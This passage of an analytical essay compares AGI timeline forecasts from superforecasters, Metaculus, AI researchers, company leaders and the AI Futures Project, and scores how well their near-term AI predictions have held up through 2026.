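The safest conclusion from the table is that the XPT superforecasters expected AGI later than Metaculus did, because they gave a later date for an easier event. Samotsvety probably also expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters. Both groups were forecasting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, and Samotsvety gave a 31% chance by 2030, while the superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035. The two-year difference between the 25% dates for Metaculus and Samotsvety means very little, because the tests differ and the forecasts were made almost two years apart. The company leaders' forecasts can't be compared with the others without knowing what the leaders meant by AGI.

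Where the researchers rank among the groups depends on the question. Their 25% date for all tasks is fifteen years before the superforecasters' date for advanced AI, even though doing every task is a much harder test. Their 25% date for all occupations is after 2051, which would put them last in the table. A fairer comparison for that answer is the superforecasters' forecast for replacing human labour. The researchers' average curve gives roughly 30% by 2070, against the superforecasters' 13%. But the 13% is a median, and the median among researchers who were asked for a probability was only 10% by 2073, so the two groups may hardly differ on this question.

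These differences limit what the table can show about 2030. Metaculus and Samotsvety give AGI a substantial chance by then, but they were forecasting machines that pass particular tests, and such machines might still be unable to do most jobs. The researchers gave an early date for machines that can do everything, but a much later one when asked about occupations.

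## Which groups have been right, and how their forecasts have moved

Nobody can score the five groups' AGI forecasts yet. But several of the groups, or people much like them, also predicted what AI would do by 2024, 2025 or 2026, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

### The first XPT results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The organisers compared those answers with the 2022 forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the answers were about what AI systems could do, and both groups had thought all four outcomes unlikely.

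| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

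The experts did better in all four cases, but the results weren't independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022. The results are closer to evidence of one mistake than of four, and a single mistake of this size favours the experts by only about three to one. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent.

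The climate questions give another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the climate experts by more. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters but the climate experts less so. The AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or they may have been optimistic about a field that happened to advance quickly.

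Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

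This mildly supports Todd's approach. He gives every group some weight, and combining forecasts helped. He also prefers to reason from the trends behind AI progress, and trends were hard to beat. But a trend in test scores gives a date for AGI only if forecasters know which score amounts to AGI, and they disagree about that.

The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. They found almost no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of disaster by 2100. This result is about risk rather than the date of AGI, but it supports the warning in Todd's table that near-term skill may not carry over to long-term forecasts. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

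### Researchers, company leaders and Todd

The published AI researchers also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd notes that in Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, the researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by around 2027, and a year later by 2025, although it could arguably do so in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. He makes a similar point about the XPT superforecasters, whose forecasts for the computing power behind AI had already proved too low.

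A later miss was much larger. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. According to Todd (2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. His October 2026 article, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews a range of forecasts, including his own.

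Experts also did not reliably correct their forecasts after seeing the pace of progress. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answered questions about a hard programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and according to a note below the post, earlier models had solved three between them. The gain was smaller than the percentages suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score predicted for the end of 2030 about five years early.

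Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. The leaders' record is better than their critics would have predicted, but it is less useful for forecasting AGI than it might seem. If the two to five years that leaders gave in January 2025 stretched in the same proportion, the range would be two to 15 years, or 2027 to 2040.

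Todd assessed his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, but he is fairly hard on himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. His only forecast that may prove too high is for the leading AI companies' revenue, though most people underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

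Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. So the people who underestimated AI's abilities weren't necessarily wrong about how soon it would change the economy, which matters for definitions of AGI that require a machine to do people's jobs.

AI 2027, the scenario Eli Lifland worked on, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the progress they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on the method, since averaging individual predictions rather than categories gives 75% on the original data. Still, the scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, was closer on several measures than most of the cautious forecasts.

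### Short and long timelines

If people who expect AGI soon had been better at predicting recent progress, that would be a reason to trust their dates. Epoch AI helped test this with a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025, mostly after seeing it on social media or in a newsletter. Respondents forecast AI's performance that year on five benchmarks, company revenue, and several other things.

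The median benchmark forecasts were good. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were a little too high for a programming test and 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. The revenue forecast was much worse, at $16 billion a year for three leading companies when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected it later, though the second group did negligibly better. People with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect AI to improve quickly on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines, disagree partly about this, and a year of benchmark results can't show which of them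 is right.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion. Nine in ten respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of those with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s. The survey is therefore weak evidence about people as sceptical as the XPT superforecasters.

### Did every group shorten its estimates?

The researchers' headline date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats both changes as part of a broad shift in forecasts from mid-century towards the near term. It says that the date for occupations depends on economic deployment as well as capability. However, the survey question was only about feasibility.

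In his review, written in early 2026, Todd calls the 2023 survey the most recent large one, but Grace had run another in December 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts was still promising the results soon, and they came out in September 2026. An update to Todd's table should start with that survey, although its answers are already two years old.

There is now some evidence that superforecasters' forecasts have changed too. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its experts and superforecasters about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets out a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

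The forecasters were predicting when more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would first exist. This avoids a long list of tests like Metaculus's, but the panel might take years to agree that a machine met the definition, or might agree too early because its members were impressed.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it would, the experts' 25% date was 2039, their median date was 2050 and their 75% date was 2065. These dates don't belong in a table like Todd's, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century.

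With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the experts' overall median date is about 2058. The overall probability reaches 25% when the conditional probability reaches 31.25%, in about 2042. Both dates are rough because they combine the median answers to two separate questions and assume that the probability rises at a steady rate between the dates given.

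The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median date of 2047. If their uncertainty has the same shape as the experts', their overall median date is around 2055. That is only five years earlier than the XPT date of 2060, but LEAP's definition seems much harder to meet, so the change in outlook is probably larger than five years. However, the two samples of superforecasters may differ.

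Better evidence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same LEAP question twice, nine months apart. It asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, though most individuals barely changed their answers. The results show the same superforecasters coming to expect more from AI on average, although the question wasn't about dates.

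Superforecasters no longer look more sceptical than experts, so the 2022 XPT tournament may be outdated as evidence of their caution. In the XPT, their date for advanced AI was fourteen years later than the experts', but in LEAP their date for AGI is three years earlier. They also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

### Metaculus, there and back

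Metaculus has the longest continuous record of any group in Todd's table, and its median date has moved both ways.

| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| March 2022 | 2056–2058 | 35 years |
| End of October 2022 | 2040 | 17 years |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
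| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years |

The latest Metaculus median is 15 April 2030, eleven days later than the median on 22 February 2025. Metaculus users have changed their minds twice since Todd's review, but the wait they forecast is now nearly two years shorter only because that much time has passed.

A community median doesn't explain why forecasts changed, but the views of people who follow the subject closely swung in similar ways. 80,000 Hours traces the optimism of early 2025 to the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were suddenly much better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers during training. Many people hoped the improvement would extend to messier work.

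By the second half of 2025, AI models could solve hard mathematical problems but couldn't reliably book a flight. Analysts also came to think that more than two thirds of the models' improvement came from giving them longer to think. Companies could make that change cheaply once, but there weren't enough chips to repeat it on the same scale. The article's author is not very confident in this explanation, because AI companies have usually found something new to scale up when an old method ran out.

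Opinion shifted again in December 2025, this time toward shorter timelines. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from July 2026, Wiblin attributed much of this to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that could finish substantial programming projects alone. Revenue then grew faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic said that AI was writing 80% of the code the company adopted. One argument for pessimism also weakened when a new analysis found that using AI for software tasks still cost about 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year.

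Wiblin was less impressed by AI's attempts to run a business. A model in charge of a café in Stockholm hired staff and found an electricity supplier, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin thinks AGI could still take until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knows whether training AI on work computers can check will make it good at work they can't check.

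Almost none of this was about robots, although the Metaculus question requires a machine that can build a model car. Its users may think that AI will soon speed up robotics research, or many may be forecasting AGI in a general sense and paying little attention to the criteria. Either way, a three-year swing is small compared with their uncertainty. In February 2025, their 25% and 75% dates were more than eleven years apart.

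### The shortest timelines

Todd puts company leaders' forecast at a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, and the year is nearly over. If it ends without AGI, that alone won't show that the forecast was wrong. A reader who began by thinking 25% and 1% equally plausible should then lean towards 1%, but only by about 57 to 43. Critics can more fairly complain that the leaders never stated the figure or agreed on what would count as success.

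Most of the dates the leaders actually gave haven't arrived yet. In January 2025 Hassabis said three to five years, which means between 2028 and 2030. Anthropic has committed more firmly, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls it unlikely to come true. It also says that a more precise account of what Anthropic meant, and of what should happen along the way, would have helped outsiders tell earlier whether the prediction was on course.

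Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo moved his date partly because of faster progress on long tasks, and partly because a new model impressed him and he lowered his requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

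The November update changed the forecasts more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7. They now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

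Their reasoning depends heavily on METR's estimate, which METR itself thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. Such an unlikely result could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Several simpler projections in the post also point to 2027 or 2028, but some of them rely on AI companies' own reports of how much AI is helping. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and said there might be errors.

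Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the move towards earlier dates is right but puts the chance that 2027 brings an AI that can take over AI research somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months, and worries that some are now overreacting.

The disagreement with the LEAP experts is far larger. AI that can do all white-collar work is close to LEAP's definition of AGI, and the experts' overall probability doesn't reach 25% until about 2042. They answered six months before the METR report, and some would presumably give earlier dates now. But their 25% date would have to be about fourteen years earlier to agree with even the low end of Lifland's range.
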